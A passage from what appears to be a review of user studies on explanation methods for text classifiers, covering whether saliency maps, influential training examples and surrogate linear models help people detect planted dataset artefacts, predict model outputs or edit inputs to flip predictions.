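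The second network also had prior knowledge of the artefact, in a sense, because it had learned from 140 models labelled by their reliance on it. It may instead have detected some other side effect of training on altered images. A test closer to real discovery would train the network on models that rely on a square and then try it on models that rely on something else. The two papers are therefore compatible. Adebayo and colleagues found that people did not reject the flawed models, and Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that the information they measured is often imperceptible to people.

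### Nine students look for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a small study of discovery in text. They planted one of three artefacts in IMDB reviews:

- **Adjectives:** they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews.
- **First names:** they replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common ones.
- **Pronouns:** they kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

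Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each completed three tasks, each with a different explanation method and a different artefact. In each task, they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and had to name the artefact and the label it went with. They could also type in their own text and see the model's prediction.

| Explanation | Artefacts identified (%) | Queries to the model | Minutes |
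|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples (RIF) | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Saliency (Integrated Gradients) | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution (RIF + gradient) | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only influential examples mostly gave up early, which suggests that even specialists struggle to work out what several long reviews have in common. Students did best with training-feature attribution, which highlights words in the influential examples, but they still missed more than half of the artefacts.

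Each percentage is an average of only nine scores. If every score were either 0 or 100%, the margin of error on the difference between saliency and training-feature attribution would be about 45 percentage points, three times the observed gap of 15. The margin would be smaller if the scores varied less, but the study still gives little reason to prefer either method. The 43-point gap between training-feature attribution and influential examples alone would be convincing even if every score were 0 or 100%.

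These artefacts were also only partly unknown, because the researchers told the students that they were looking for words that correlate with sentiment. Nobody had to consider length, style or word order. No group worked without explanations, so we can't tell how many artefacts the students would have found just by querying the model. The researchers also left out word counts, reasoning that they do not explain particular errors. Yet the planted words nearly determined the labels in the training data, so the students might well have found them faster with a simple PMI list.

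### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Someone who has learned what a model relies on should be better at predicting its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses about a film-review classifier and a model that predicts income from a table of personal data. In one test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new ones, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted again. In the other test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited version of an input, with and without an explanation of its original prediction. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so students could not succeed by simply giving the right answer.

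On film reviews, students were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of 9.6. None of the other four kinds of explanation had a significant effect either, including one that combined all the rest. The margins are wide, so these explanations could have helped somewhat without the study detecting it. LIME did help on the income data, by 11.3 points.

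One example shows how a local explanation can mislead. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave the five words it selected very small weights, which suggests that changing them would make little difference. But an edited version replaced three of them, and the prediction became negative.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions. Asking users whether they find an explanation helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

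*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) uses a task in which people have few useful suspicions. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People do this with about 60% accuracy, and BERT with 89.8%. In the training phase, 173 crowdworkers guessed the model's answer, saw an explanation and edited the review to lower the model's confidence, with predictions and highlights updating as they typed. The edits had to preserve the reviewer's experience of the hotel. In the test phase, the crowdworkers did the same without explanations.

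Besides LIME and Integrated Gradients, the study tried explanations from a linear model trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 other reviews. One group saw words highlighted according to this model's weights. Another group also saw a list of the 20 words that most strongly indicated each label. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Explanation in training | Correct guesses (%) | Predictions flipped, training (%) | Predictions flipped, test (%) |
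|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Linear model's weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| Linear model's weights and word list | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. Integrated Gradients helped them edit reviews while it was visible, but the benefit did not carry over to the test. The word list had a lasting effect, more than doubling the share of predictions people could flip in the test.

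This is the best evidence in these studies for summarising a model over many examples, because the list gave people patterns they would otherwise have had to piece together from separate heat maps. The evidence doesn't show that people could tell which patterns were artefacts. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the additional reviews, but it can list only single words.

People followed the highlights whether or not they were useful. With LIME, 67% of participants' first substitutions replaced a word in the top 20% of highlighted words, a higher share than with any other explanation. Yet LIME was no better than showing no explanation.

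### How readers misread highlighted words

Even a faithful heat map can give readers the wrong impression. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English reviews each, with words coloured at random. The participants rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Since the colour showed the importance directly, nothing else should have affected the ratings.

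Colour had by far the largest effect, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and drifted upwards over the session. Words with strong sentiment were rated higher than other words of the same colour, which suggests that people partly reported what they themselves considered important.

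The effect of word length appeared again with 25 German speakers on a fact-checking task and with 60 English speakers who saw real Integrated Gradients scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it on Wikipedia texts with both random and SHAP scores.

Readers' own opinions are the most serious obstacle to finding unknown artefacts. One participant saw a full stop coloured red but rated it only 3 because they could not see why it would matter. Yet the tweet classifier that Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined did depend on full stops, and a reader who discounts whatever seems irrelevant would overlook this kind of artefact.

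Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length and that adjusting the colours reduced the drift over a session. These changes help people see the scores more accurately, but would not stop a reader from dismissing a highlighted full stop as a mistake.
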